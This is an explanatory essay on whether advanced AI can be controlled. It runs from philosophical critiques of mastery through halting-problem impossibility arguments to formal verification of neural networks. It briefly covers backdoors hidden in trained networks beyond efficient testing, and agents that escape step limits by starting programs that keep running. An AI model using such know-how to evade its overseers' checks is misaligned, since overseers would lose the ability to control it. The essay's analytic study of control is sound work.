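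Wiener and Samuel were closer on what people should do, since both left it to people to decide which problems to delegate to machines. In U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, Wiener said that machines could get the upper hand if people were not realistic about them, and that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness". Samuel (1962), in *Artificial Intelligence*, denied that AI was a threat, but he described it as a way of handling problems that people ought to delegate.

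### The master who forgets how

Wiener also argued that slavery, apart from its cruelty, contradicts itself, because the owner wants a slave who is intelligent enough to help him and also completely subservient. He imagined that clever Greek philosophers enslaved in Rome must often have controlled their duller masters.

The comparison assumes that intelligence brings purposes of its own, which Samuel denied. Chess programs now beat every human player and still do nothing except play chess. But a weaker version of the paradox holds even if the servant never rebels. A master can use a servant's intelligence only by leaving some details for the servant to decide. The owner of an AI agent, for example, can let it choose and book a flight, or he can keep the decision by approving each booking himself. People can choose how much to delegate, so control is still possible, but more control means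 making more of the decisions themselves.

G. W. F. Hegel described another drawback of mastery in his *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807). Two people each want the other to recognise them as free. They fight, and the one who gives in to the fear of death becomes the servant. The master enjoys goods without working for them, but depends on the servant to produce them. The recognition he won also means little to him, because it comes from someone he doesn't regard as an equal. Meanwhile, the servant gains skill by shaping things and comes to see his own mind in what he has made.

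The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh uses this story in *The Tragedy of the Master* (2015) to challenge the familiar warning that robots will enslave people. He argues that the main problem is that people remain masters. Automation threatens to leave them vulnerable, because they depend on it, and alienated, because they no longer deal directly with the world. They also risk becoming automated themselves. People still have to keep the machines running, but Coeckelbergh doesn't count monitoring a machine as work, which in his sense requires handling the material world. He does count repair, because it takes know-how.

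A sergeant who watches the reconnaissance drone's labels appear on a map learns little about telling tanks from tractors. If the software fails, he may be unable to identify them by eye, which is close to Crogan's fear about soldiers and swarms. A technician who repairs the drone's motor keeps more of the relevant skill. Learned software is harder to repair because it has no single part she can take out and inspect, so she has to gather new examples and retrain it.

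Hegel's servant learns from his work because he is conscious of it, and we need not suppose that a detector is conscious of its work. Coeckelbergh himself questions the language of masters and slaves, and thinks it is useful mainly for showing relations between people, such as who gains power and who loses a job. On that reading, the army depends less on the detector than on the company that can retrain it. The army can reduce this dependence by keeping some soldiers in practice and employing its own engineers, though both cost money that automation was supposed to save.

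Masters may also grow attached to the machines that serve them. *The Master/iSlave Dialectic*, which applies Hegel to robots in war, describes soldiers who name their robots, protect them and even risk their lives to save them. If an army bought the robots to spare soldiers such risks, this attachment partly defeats that purpose.

### Fitting ends to means

The Czech writer Karel Čapek introduced the word robot, from *robota*, the forced labour of serfs, in his play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in January 1921. The robots in the play are artificial workers made of flesh, each able to do the work of two and a half men, and they eventually overthrow humanity. Jordan points out in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the Word ‘Robot’* that people are doomed before the revolt begins, because they have grown so much like their machines that they no longer have children.

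Čapek complained that critics paid too much attention to the robots. *RUR*, an online introduction to the play, quotes his 1923 reply in London's *Saturday Review*, in which he said he was "much more interested in men than in Robots". He also wrote that people who think they are masters of industry are themselves mastered by it. A manufacturer whose workers, customers and creditors depend on steady output may be unable to stop the factory even after he sees the harm it does.

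In Čapek's play, Domin, who runs the robot factory, wanted to free people from drudgery, while the engineer Alquist would rather lay one brick than make grandiose plans. The Czech novelist Ivan Klíma sides with Alquist in *Čapek’s Modern Apocalypse*. Klíma thinks Čapek was attacking the delusion that a person can make the world conform to his own idea. In his view, such a person stops noticing how complicated the world is and upsets something he never saw. This criticism resembles the charge of idealism against AI's donors, but it applies to any grand scheme, including a worldwide halt to AI.

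Jacques Ellul, a French sociologist, extended the thought beyond industry in *The Technological Society* (1954). He used "technique" to mean all methods rationally developed for efficiency, in offices and advertising as much as in factories. He argued that technique had become autonomous. Once a more efficient method exists, those who decline it fall behind those who adopt it, so the method spreads without anyone having to decide that it is good. This describes an arms race well but is weaker as a general law, because states can change the competition. Many ban human reproductive cloning, for example, so a clinic that obeys the ban doesn't lose customers to a legal competitor in the same country. Ellul also denied that the outcome was inevitable. In the foreword to the American edition, he allowed that enough people might become aware of the threat to change course.

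In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the American political theorist Langdon Winner described how people in organisations change their ends to suit the means they have, which he called reverse adaptation. Suppose an army adopts a detector to protect a town, and the detector counts tanks well but can't recognise frightened civilians. The detector works as ordered, but after a year the staff report progress in tanks found, promote officers who find more, and struggle to discuss protecting the town because they have no number for it.

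*The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* presents this as the darkest of the rival ideas of control because it needs no powerful or hostile machine. The essay's everyday example is a software bug that users work around for so long that they forget it is a bug. In its military example, armies buy communications systems to let junior officers act more freely, but generals can't resist using the video link to command corporals. The systems grow too complex for their operators to manage, battles speed up, and analysts advise handing still more decisions to machines. People make all the decisions that lead to this, though to an outsider it could look as if a hidden intelligence were manipulating the army for its own benefit.

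But people sometimes revise their ends for good reasons. Someone who buys a telephone for emergencies and then uses it to talk to her sister has adapted her ends to a means, and she is better off. To distinguish her case from the army's, people need a way to compare what they do now with what they wanted before. Winner proposed deliberately disconnecting parts of a technical system, as an experiment, to find out what people depend on and whether they still want it. An organisation that can tolerate the experiment still has some control, but Winner's worry applies fully to one that can't.

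### The shipwreck in the ship

The French theorist Paul Virilio held that every invention brings its own accident, as the ship brought the shipwreck and the railway brought the derailment. He thought people should put accidents on show, in a museum if necessary, instead of treating them as embarrassing exceptions to progress. Sociologists later developed a theory of why some systems produce accidents in normal operation, but Virilio made the simpler claim that an invention creates a possibility of failure that did not exist before it.

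Virilio's claim is a convincing reason to expect no perfect machines, but it doesn't establish how often machines will fail. The invention of the ship brought shipwrecks, and the number of wrecks per voyage depended on charts, lighthouses, radio and loading rules. A shipping line can therefore accept the claim and still cut its losses by nine tenths.

Virilio made a stronger claim about networks, fearing a general accident that would happen everywhere at once because instant communication ties everything together. Suppose a thousand ferries each have an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of sinking each year. On average one sinks every ten years, and owners can learn from the wreck. Now suppose the same software steers all thousand, with a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of a fault that sinks them all. The average is still one ferry every ten years, but all the losses come in a single day, with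 no earlier wreck to learn from. The remedy is to run some ferries on different software, which is expensive and less convenient than a common system.

### Mastery as an outlook

The German philosopher Martin Heidegger's objection to the wish to master machines would hold even if there were never another accident. *The Question Concerning Technology* starts from the ordinary view that technology is a means to human ends, which Heidegger agrees is correct. On that view, all that matters is using technology properly, so people want to master it. He observes that this wish becomes "all the more urgent the more technology threatens to slip from human control".

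Heidegger thinks the ordinary view of technology misses the way of seeing things that makes modern technology special. An old wooden bridge over the Rhine joined the banks and left the river as it was, but a hydroelectric plant dams the river, and people then see it as a supplier of water power. He calls whatever people see in this way standing-reserve, meaning stock on call for further use. People can become stock too, as the phrase "human resources" suggests. A forester may walk the same path as his grandfather and yet be part of the supply of cellulose to paper mills, whether he knows it or not.

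Heidegger calls this outlook Enframing, and he says that regulating and securing are its chief characteristics. Mastering a dangerous technology means regulating and securing it, so people who respond to the danger by seeking mastery apply the same outlook again, this time to the machines and their operators. For instance, a plan for human oversight of a weapon might list the operator's reaction time beside the delay in the radio link, treating both the operator and the link as components.

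In *Existential Risk and the Technological Understanding of Being*, Hecker (2018) argues that the research on human extinction that Bostrom began, and that Tallinn and Musk have supported, turns the future into a technological optimisation problem. Open Philanthropy's reasoning about expected value fits this description well, since it multiplies probability by value for the survival of humanity just as it does for any other benefit.

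None of this shows that control fails. A fuse protects a house whatever its owner's attitude to nature, and Heidegger says that the threat does not come first from lethal machines. A person can also want to control one machine without wanting to control everything. A nurse who checks the alarm on a ventilator is securing a piece of equipment, and she may do it because she sees the patient as more than a case to process. Heidegger offers her no better way to check the alarm. He holds that human action can never directly counter the danger he has in mind, and he looks to reflection and perhaps to art. Yet he writes that the way things appear to people in an age is "never a fate that compels", and he rejects both pushing on blindly with technology and cursing it as the devil's work.

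If one accepts his account of the outlook, his argument does show that success at controlling machines would not settle whether people are living well. People with complete control of their machines could still value forests only as cellulose.

### Redesign and upkeep

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg accepts much of the criticism of modern technology but not its pessimism. In books such as *Questioning Technology* (1999), he argues that efficiency rarely determines a single design. Usually several designs would work, and the choice between them depends on the interests of whoever has influence. Later users assume the chosen design was the only rational one and forget that it was disputed. People with other interests can reopen the dispute if they gain influence.

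One of Feenberg's examples is the steamboat boiler. In 1816, American officials began to ask how to make boilers safer, but boilermakers and shipowners resisted, and Congress did not pass an effective law until 1852. By his account, steamboat explosions killed or injured more than 5,000 people in the meantime. Engineers had known for years how to build stronger boilers, so politics caused much of the delay. After the law, safety became part of what engineers meant by a good boiler. Feenberg also describes how French users of Minitel, a network the state had set up for looking up information, turned it into a way to send one another messages.

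This is a good answer to Ellul, because it shows people changing what counts as efficient. It doesn't answer Wiener, since a public hearing is even slower than an operator. It only partly answers Winner. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* reports his complaint that scholars study who shaped a technology and neglect its later effects. The essay's example is a story that the planner Robert Moses had engineers build low overpasses on Long Island to keep buses, and so the poor, away from the beaches. Later research discredited the story, but a bridge that is too low for a bus stops the bus whatever its designer intended. Citizens therefore have to keep watching what a system does after they have helped to design it. They will also disagree about what it should do. The essay quotes Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, two planning scholars who wrote in 1973 that a pluralistic society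 has no undisputed public good by which to judge a policy correct.

Engineers have long worked without perfect mastery. A thermostat set to 20 degrees may switch the heating on at 19.5 and off at 20.5, because it responds only once the temperature has drifted. The 1852 steamboat law provided for inspectors as well as better boilers, because a boiler that is safe when new can corrode. Such control is partial and lasts only as long as somebody maintains it. In April 1865 the overcrowded steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, shortly after mechanics had hurriedly patched a boiler, and more than a thousand people died.

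Maintained control also gives the master something to do. Coeckelbergh's remark about repair suggests that people who keep a system in order understand it better than people who only receive its output. But corrections work only if people notice an error in time and can survive it. They usually can with a warm room or a mislabelled tractor, but they could not with Virilio's general accident or the machine Yudkowsky and Soares fear, which would allow no second attempt.

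### Impossible, costly or undesirable

Only Wiener and Virilio give reasons to call any kind of control impossible, and each rules out only a narrow kind. Wiener argues that people can't supervise a machine in real time if it finishes before they can judge what it is doing, and Virilio that every invention has some way of failing. To show that control in general is impossible, someone would also have to show that limits set in advance fail, and neither Wiener's article nor Virilio's remark about shipwrecks does that.

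The arguments about slaves, servants, factories and reverse adaptation concern what a master must give up to stay in control. He can keep his skills, slow the machine down, maintain a manual alternative and ask from time to time whether he still wants what the machine delivers. A single army or company can do all of this if it accepts the sacrifices. When rivals refuse to make them, the disadvantage may be so great that nobody keeps control, and then Ellul's description comes true even though no law of history required it.

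Heidegger's argument is only about the ideal of mastery, and so is the part of Klíma's reading of Čapek that condemns the wish to remake the world. A person could accept both and still want a drone to have a recall button.

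## Does mathematics rule out full control?

Several computer scientists claim to have proved that nobody can guarantee the safety of a sufficiently capable machine, which would rule out far more control than Wiener or Virilio did. Their argument starts from a 1930s theorem about computer programs that never stop. Nobody disputes the theorem itself, but people disagree about what it implies for the machines that engineers actually build.

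### Programs that never stop

Some programs eventually stop, such as one that counts down from ten to zero, while others run forever, such as one that counts up from one until it reaches a negative number. The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program isn't enough to decide this, because a program that is still running after a year may stop the next day.

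Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem in every case, and Alonzo Church reached an equivalent result independently. The proof assumes that a solution exists and derives a contradiction:

1. Suppose someone has written a program H that takes the text of any program and an input, always finishes, and correctly outputs "stops" or "runs forever".
2. Write a second program, D, that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program stops when it receives its own text as input. If H outputs "stops", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
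3. Now give D its own text. If H outputs "stops", D loops forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D stops. H is wrong either way, so no such program exists.

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) compare H to a library catalogue that states whether each book will have a sequel. An author who looks up her own book and then does the opposite makes the catalogue wrong.

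A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some program always finishes and gives the right answer in every case. The halting problem is undecidable, but many of its cases are easy, like the countdown.

### From stopping to harm

No checker can decide, for every program, whether it will ever do harm, because such a checker would solve the halting problem, which is unsolvable. For any program Q that only calculates, and so harms nobody when run, someone could write a program P that runs Q and then does something harmful, such as ordering a drone to fire. P would do harm exactly if Q stops, so the checker's answer about P would also show whether Q stops.

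For example, Q could search for an even number greater than two that is not the sum of two prime numbers, and stop when it finds one. In 1742 Christian Goldbach conjectured that no such number exists, and mathematicians have tried to prove it ever since. To certify that P is harmless, the checker would have to establish that Goldbach was right. It would also have to settle every other question that someone could write into Q.

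Henry Gordon Rice generalised the argument in 1953. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have a behavioural property and others lack it, no program can decide for every program whether it has that property. *Intent-Driven Computing* (2026) gives two business examples of such properties: whether an AI agent uses only approved software interfaces and whether it stays within its refund limit. A list of forbidden programs wouldn't help either. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) points out that anyone can produce infinitely many different programs that compute the same thing, for instance by adding parts that never run.

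Harm is easier to confirm than safety. Someone who runs P in a simulation will see the order to fire if it ever comes, so a checker could eventually identify any harmful program. But no amount of waiting can show that the order will never come. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) extends this asymmetry to everything an observer can see a program do, including the operations it carries out. Any finite set of rules for certifying programs will either leave some safe programs uncertified or certify a harmful one.

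### Containing a superintelligence

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply the reduction to the control problem that Bostrom described. They imagine a function that decides whether a program R will harm humans on input D, which for a superintelligent machine is the state of the world. A second function runs R only if the first finds no harm. They use a program like P to prove that no program can compute the first function for every R and D.

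The proof in "Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained" is about arbitrary programs. To apply it to a superintelligence, the paper assumes that the machine can imitate any other computer, on inputs as complex as the world. Predicting whether the machine will do harm then includes predicting what any program it might run will do. The paper concludes that total containment is impossible in principle.

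The impossibility result of Alfonseca and colleagues depends largely on their definition of containment, which requires a control strategy to stop the machine when there is reason to predict harm and to let it act otherwise. Under this definition, a guard who keeps the machine switched off forever fails to contain it, although most people would say he had succeeded. Alfonseca and colleagues know that people could isolate a machine completely, but they object that doing so would give up its benefits. They show that it is impossible to prevent all harm without ever blocking a harmless action.

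The proof also relies on the assumption that someone has defined harm precisely enough for a program to recognise it. It represents harm as a single instruction called HarmHumans(), but real harm carries no such label. When the drone's detector puts a tank on the shared map, the message looks the same whether the object is a tank or a tractor, so a checker could not identify a false message even if it could solve the halting problem.

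Alfonseca and colleagues concede that people run programs on their phones every day without proof of safety and are right to be confident in practice. They also concede that approximate methods might reduce the error rate to any level above zero, and that formal verification works on restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains. They doubt that these restrictions would be useful for superintelligence, because people would want it to work on problems like epidemics and climate change. They may be right, but this is a judgement about which programs will be useful and is not part of the theorem.

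### One program or every program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which Tallinn helped to found, objected that newspapers had read too much into the result. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops, which anyone can predict. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Rice's theorem rules out a method that works on every program, but engineers need to know only about the program they are working on, and they can design it to be easy to check.

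One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples supports this reply. A busy beaver is a very simple machine, with a fixed number of internal states, that writes as many symbols as possible before it stops. No program can identify the busy beavers for every number of states. When they wrote, nobody knew whether about 40 of the five-state machines would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration settled all of them with a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine that stops runs for more than 47,176,870 steps. People can keep solving larger cases of an undecidable problem, but they need new ideas each time. The example is also a warning, because five-state machines are far simpler than any useful neural network and still occupied mathematicians for decades.

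CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligence must run arbitrary programs, because engineers could build one that doesn't. This is possible, but the trend is toward AI agents that write and run new programs. Programmers value the agents partly for this ability, so a company that removed it would make its product safer but reduce demand for it.

A machine that can run any program need not behave unpredictably. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* argues from Turing's theorem, and from Kurt Gödel's related theorem about the limits of formal proof, that any sufficiently expressive AI system will display undecidable behaviour. This infers too quickly what a system will do from what it can do. Modern spreadsheet software can in principle carry out any computation, but a family that uses it to add up the rent and the groceries can predict what it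 will do. As Turing observed, a person with pencil and paper can also carry out any program step by step, and this ability does not make people unpredictable.

A checker can also reject any program it cannot show to be safe. According to *Intent-Driven Computing*, no analysis of arbitrary programs can be sound, complete and decidable at once. A sound safety checker never passes a harmful program, a complete one passes every harmless program, and a decidable one always finishes. Most engineers can do without completeness. A very simple checker might pass only programs whose text contains no command to fire and no way of creating one. It would reject P even if Q ran forever and the order never came, but rejecting a harmless program endangers nobody. Such a checker must reject some safe programs. Whether those include programs people need is a practical question that the theorem does not settle.

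Another option is to enforce a rule without predicting what the agent will do. If a shop limits its agent to 500 dollars in refunds a day, the payment system can add up the refunds and refuse any that would exceed the limit, whatever program the agent runs. This works when a computer can tell from what has happened so far whether the next action would break the rule. It works less well for harm that comes from a combination of permitted actions, and *Intent-Driven Computing* argues that guardrails around single actions miss such combinations.

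### Yampolskiy's wider case

Yampolskiy (2022), who described the passenger's four kinds of control over a car, makes a broader claim in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*: people can never fully control advanced AI and can hope at best for safer AI. He exempts simple systems, such as a program that plays tic-tac-toe, which he considers fully controllable. There are at most 19,683 ways to fill a tic-tac-toe board with crosses, noughts and blanks, so a computer can check them all. He is concerned with the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself. His arguments include short proofs, analogies and a great many quotations, which deserve different degrees of trust.

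One of the proofs concerns explicit control, under which a machine follows orders literally. Suppose a person orders the machine to "Disobey!" If it obeys, it has disobeyed, and if it disobeys, it has done what the order required. The logic is sound, and it shows that no machine can carry out every order a person can put into words. But a machine could report that the order makes no sense and wait for another. The paradox doesn't affect a drone whose operator can press a recall button.

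He also offers a proof that a superintelligence is unpredictable. He argues that a person who could predict all its decisions could also make them, and so would be just as intelligent, which contradicts the definition of superintelligence. The proof is valid only if predicting a decision takes as much intelligence as making it. Someone of ordinary intelligence with enough time could follow the machine's program by hand and arrive at each decision years after the machine did. The proof also doesn't rule out predicting some things about a superintelligence. A weak chess player can't predict a strong program's next move, but she can predict that the program will win and make only legal moves.

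Yampolskiy accepts that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result only for arbitrary programs. He also quotes Stuart Russell's objection that people will design AI themselves and won't have to deal with a machine from outer space. Yampolskiy replies by estimating that about 1% of researchers work on safety, because about 10,000 people attended a leading machine learning conference and perhaps 100 went to its safety workshop. If each safety researcher is ten times as productive as the others, they do 10 parts in 109 of the work, or about 9%. He takes this to leave a 91% chance that the first general AI will come from people who did not design it for safety, and concludes that people will probably have to deal with an arbitrary AI.

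The estimate is crude, since a few companies build the largest systems and conference attendance is weak evidence of what those companies do. It also relies on two meanings of "arbitrary". In Rice's theorem, the word means that a method must work for every possible program. In the estimate, it means that someone built a program without much thought for safety. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out a proof about one particular program, even a carelessly built one. Such a proof may be very hard to find, which is a good reason to worry about careless designers, but that is an engineering problem and has little to do with undecidability.

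Much of the rest of the article consists of quotations from other fields, including economics, control theory and astronomy. Yampolskiy admits that he has to "cherry-pick quotes" and urges readers to consult the originals. Some of the quotations report real theorems. Kenneth Arrow proved, for example, that no voting method can combine people's rankings into a collective ranking while meeting a short list of reasonable conditions, so no machine can combine everybody's preferences in a way that meets all of those conditions. This is a serious difficulty for anyone who wants a machine to govern humanity, but it doesn't apply to keeping a drone inside a box on the map, because that task doesn't involve combining people's preferences.

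Yampolskiy (2016) proposes in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* that capability and control are like position and momentum in quantum physics, where more precision about one means less about the other. This is only an analogy, because physicists derive their limit from the equations of quantum mechanics and he gives no such derivation.

The main argument of that article is a regress. A proof is only as trustworthy as whoever checks it, and any checker, human or mechanical, can make mistakes. Each checker therefore needs another checker, until nobody is left. Yampolskiy makes the argument largely by quoting mathematicians and philosophers, but it holds up as a case against absolute certainty. It applies equally to a proof about a bridge, so it isn't specific to AI. Adding checkers can also reduce the doubt quickly. If three checkers work independently and each misses one error in a hundred,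 all three will miss only one in a million. Real checkers may share a blind spot, which would make the figure worse. He concedes that methods of this kind could provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for", and most engineers mean no more than that by a guarantee.

Yampolskiy makes a stronger point when he says that nobody has proved people can control a superintelligence. He thinks researchers should settle this before they try to build one. But Yudkowsky, whom he quotes, once objected that anyone who calls a safe design impossible is making a claim about every design people could ever think of. Neither side has a proof about superintelligence, and the lack of one supports caution more than it supports the claim that control is mathematically impossible.

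### Programs that have to stop

The reduction works because nobody knows whether Q will stop. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building AI only from programs that always stop. A single pass through an ordinary neural network always stops, because it consists of a fixed number of multiplications and additions. An input of L bits has 2ᴸ possible values, so a checker could run the network on all of them and look at every output. The safety of the network is then decidable if someone can supply what Melo and colleagues call a judge, a program that decides whether a given output is acceptable for a given input.

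The limit on the input is as important as the guarantee of stopping. A program could receive a whole number n, run another program, Q, for n steps, and do harm only if Q has stopped by then. It finishes for every n, but whether some n leads to harm depends on whether Q ever stops, so the problem is still undecidable if n has no limit.

A decidable problem can still be impossible to solve in practice. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. With 100,000 possible tokens and 1,000 positions, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰⁰, or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰, possible inputs. A computer checking a billion billion inputs every second since the Big Bang would have covered fewer than 10³⁶ by now. Checking the drone's detector is no easier, because each photograph contains about 150,000 eight-bit numbers, which gives roughly 2 to the power of 1.2 million possible pictures.

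Melo and colleagues suggest getting around this by running the judge on each output as the network produces it. If the judge rejects an output, the system replaces it with a harmless one prepared in advance. The combined system then satisfies the judge on every input, even though nobody has checked the network itself. This guarantee is only as good as the judge. A program can easily check whether a number lies between 0 and 1, but to check whether the object in a photograph is really a tank, it would have to do the task that people built the network to do.

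A checker can also use the network's structure to avoid trying every input. Engineers call each unit in the basic network described earlier a ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, because it replaces negative sums with zero. Once a checker knows which units pass on their sums and which output zero, the rest of the calculation is a linear formula that a computer can examine quickly. But 300 units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ of these on-off patterns, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Many patterns never occur, and practical verification tools save time by skipping whole groups of patterns.

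Nobody knows a method that can quickly verify every neural network. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A computer can quickly confirm that a given input violates a property, but finding such an input may take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Most computer scientists believe that no method avoids this in general, but nobody has proved it.

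The difficulty is that a few units can do logic. If a and b are each 0 or 1, a unit that computes a + b − 1 and replaces negative results with zero outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Units like this can encode a logic puzzle with thousands of conditions. The checker has to solve that puzzle to find out whether any input makes the network output 1.

Some recent results cover wider classes of system. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports a proof by Agarwal that, for networks that make a single pass, checking any non-trivial alignment property over all inputs is NP-hard, or at least as hard as the NP-complete problems. For architectures that can carry out any computation, the same problem is undecidable. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) similarly separates hardness from undecidability, and finds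 that checking even a fixed, finite system can be PSPACE-hard, which computer scientists believe is harder still. *The Alignment Trap* (2025) claims that there are barriers to finding, learning and storing a perfectly safe policy, as well as to checking one.

Hardness results like these describe the worst case, so they don't determine how long a particular network takes to check. Software routinely solves logic problems from chip design with millions of variables, although the general problem is NP-complete. This should encourage engineers who can choose a network that is easy to check. It is less reassuring when someone wants the check to fail, because cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, whoever trains a network can hide behaviour in it that no efficient test will find.

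### Agents that loop

A language model produces one token per pass, and its operator can stop it after a fixed number of tokens. An agent puts the model inside a loop. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the cycle repeats until the model signals that the task is done. If the agent can write notes to files and read them later, nothing in the model's network limits how much the agent can store.

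This restores the conditions of Turing's theorem. His abstract computer had a small, fixed set of rules and an endless tape to write on. Here the network can act as the rules and the files as the tape, so in principle such an agent can carry out any program, including Q. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) shows that Rice's theorem applies to interactive agents too, by treating the whole exchange between an agent and its surroundings as the output of a single program. A proof about one pass through the model therefore establishes little about what the agent will do over a week.

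Real computers have finite memory, so strictly speaking every agent on a real machine is decidable. But a machine with one gigabyte of memory has 2 to the power of eight billion possible states. Melo and colleagues point out that a computer would have to be much larger than the one it was checking, and people would then need an even larger computer to check the checker.

They propose giving agents a counter that forces them to stop after a set number of steps. If an agent may take 50 steps and reads up to 1,000 tokens at each, there are at most 10²⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ sequences it could read, which makes its safety decidable again but no easier to check by brute force. They also suggest giving the agent a goal whose value falls the longer it runs, until stopping is better than continuing. This protects people only if training has given the agent that goal, whereas a counter outside the agent works whatever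 its goals are.

The counter also has to cover everything the agent starts. An agent that stops after 50 steps may already have started a program on another computer, and that program will keep running unless it has its own limit.

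## What can be proved about a trained network before it is used?

For some real neural networks, computer programs can prove that the network meets a specification for every input in a given range, including inputs nobody has tried. In the worst case, checking a network this way can take impossibly long. So far the programs work best on small networks and narrow specifications. Proving a broader claim, such as that a machine will not injure anyone, also requires a mathematical description of the world around the machine.

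### Bounding an output

Consider a network with two inputs, a and b, and one output, y:

y = ReLU(2a − b) − ReLU(a + b)

A ReLU passes on a positive number and replaces a negative one with zero. Suppose a is always between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, and engineers want to prove that y stays above −0.3. They could test thousands of combinations of a and b and still miss a violation between the points they tried.

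The simplest method of proof, interval bound propagation, calculates the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities before it:

1. The value of 2a − b is lowest when a is 0.4 and b is 0.3, which gives 0.5. It is highest when a is 0.6 and b is 0.1, which gives 1.1.
2. The value of a + b lies between 0.5 and 0.9.
3. Neither value can be negative, so both units pass them on unchanged.
4. The lowest first value minus the highest second value is 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4. The highest first value minus the lowest second value is 1.1 − 0.5 = 0.6. So y lies between −0.4 and 0.6.

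This range is correct, because y never leaves it, but it is too wide to prove that y stays above −0.3. That claim is still true, because both units are always active, so y equals (2a − b) − (a + b), or a − 2b, which lies between −0.2 and 0.4. The interval method combined the lowest value of the first unit, which requires a to be 0.4, with the highest value of the second, which requires a to be 0.6, and no input can meet both requirements. In a deep network, this extra width can build up from layer to layer until the final range is useless.

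Linear bound propagation gives tighter bounds by carrying formulas in a and b through the network instead of plain ranges. Here it gives a − 2b, which proves the claim. It is less precise when a unit is active for some inputs and inactive for others. If a could range from 0 to 0.6, then 2a − b would range from −0.3 to 1.1, and no single linear formula would match the first unit's output.

The method then replaces the unit with a straight line that never rises above the unit's output. The line αx works for any α between 0 and 1, because ReLU(x) is always at least αx. Setting α to 0 gives a lower bound of −0.9 for y, setting it to 1 gives −0.6, and setting it to one half gives −0.45, which is the true minimum. A leading verification program, α,β-CROWN, uses gradients to search for good values of α, much as training uses them to search for good weights.

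### Dividing the problem

In larger networks, even the best lines usually give loose bounds, so programs divide the problem into cases. With the wider range for a, either 2a − b is negative and the first unit outputs zero, or the unit outputs 2a − b. Each case has an exact formula, and a bound that holds in both cases holds for the whole network. An exact method can work through all the cases. Branch and bound saves time by first calculating a quick bound for each case, then dividing only the cases where that bound isn't good enough.

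Programs can also divide the range of the inputs. In the original example, the interval method proves the claim if it treats three ranges of a separately. Its lower bound for y is −0.25 when a is between 0.4 and 0.45, and −0.2 when a is between 0.45 and 0.5 or between 0.5 and 0.6. All three bounds are above −0.3, so simple arithmetic is enough when the ranges are small.

Both ways of dividing the problem can require a great deal of computation. The number of on-off patterns can double with each extra unit. Halving the range of each input once creates 32 pieces for a network with five inputs, but 2 to the power of 150,000 for one that takes a colour photograph as 150,000 inputs. Good bounds let a program discard most cases early, but nobody can be sure beforehand how many it will have to examine.

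The programs also look for counterexamples, since a single input that breaks the specification proves that the network does not meet it. They start from an input and change it step by step to bring the output closer to a violation. If the search finds nothing and the bounds remain too loose, the program runs out of time without an answer.

### Advice for avoiding collisions

The best-known early test of these methods was ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Its designers had calculated the best advice for a huge number of situations, but the table took up about two gigabytes, too much for the aircraft's computers. So they trained 45 small networks to approximate it in about three megabytes. Each network receives five numbers that describe the positions, headings and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice. These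 are clear of conflict, weak left, strong left, weak right and strong right, and the system recommends the one with the lowest score.

In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is hard in general. In the same paper, they checked ten properties of these collision-avoidance networks, each of which has 300 ReLU units in six layers. One property was that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Some of the original checks took days or never finished.

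The ACAS Xu networks are still used to test verification programs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports the results of an annual contest between these programs. Four of the ten properties apply to all 45 networks and six to one network each, making 186 problems. With a limit of 116 seconds per problem, three programs solved all 186. They proved that the property held in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47. α,β-CROWN solved many in about two seconds each.

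A counterexample doesn't necessarily mean that two aircraft would collide. Another property requires that "clear of conflict" never has the worst score when the other aircraft is far away and much slower, and a network that breaks this rule might only order a pointless turn. A proof that a network gives sensible advice at one moment doesn't show that the aircraft will stay apart, because that also depends on how they respond to a series of instructions.

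### How large a network can anyone verify?

Verification methods can now handle much larger networks than those of ACAS Xu. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), a textbook, reported that methods based on bounds had handled networks with up to a million neurons, mostly to show that small changes to an image would not alter its label. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023) found that the competition's networks and specifications grew in size and complexity every year from 2020 to 2022.

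α,β-CROWN won the main track of the 2026 competition, solving 3,164 of the 3,373 problems (about 94%). It found proofs for 1,982 and counterexamples for 1,182. The table shows its results on some of the networks.

| Networks | Parameters in each | Problems | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | about 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
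| Traffic-sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
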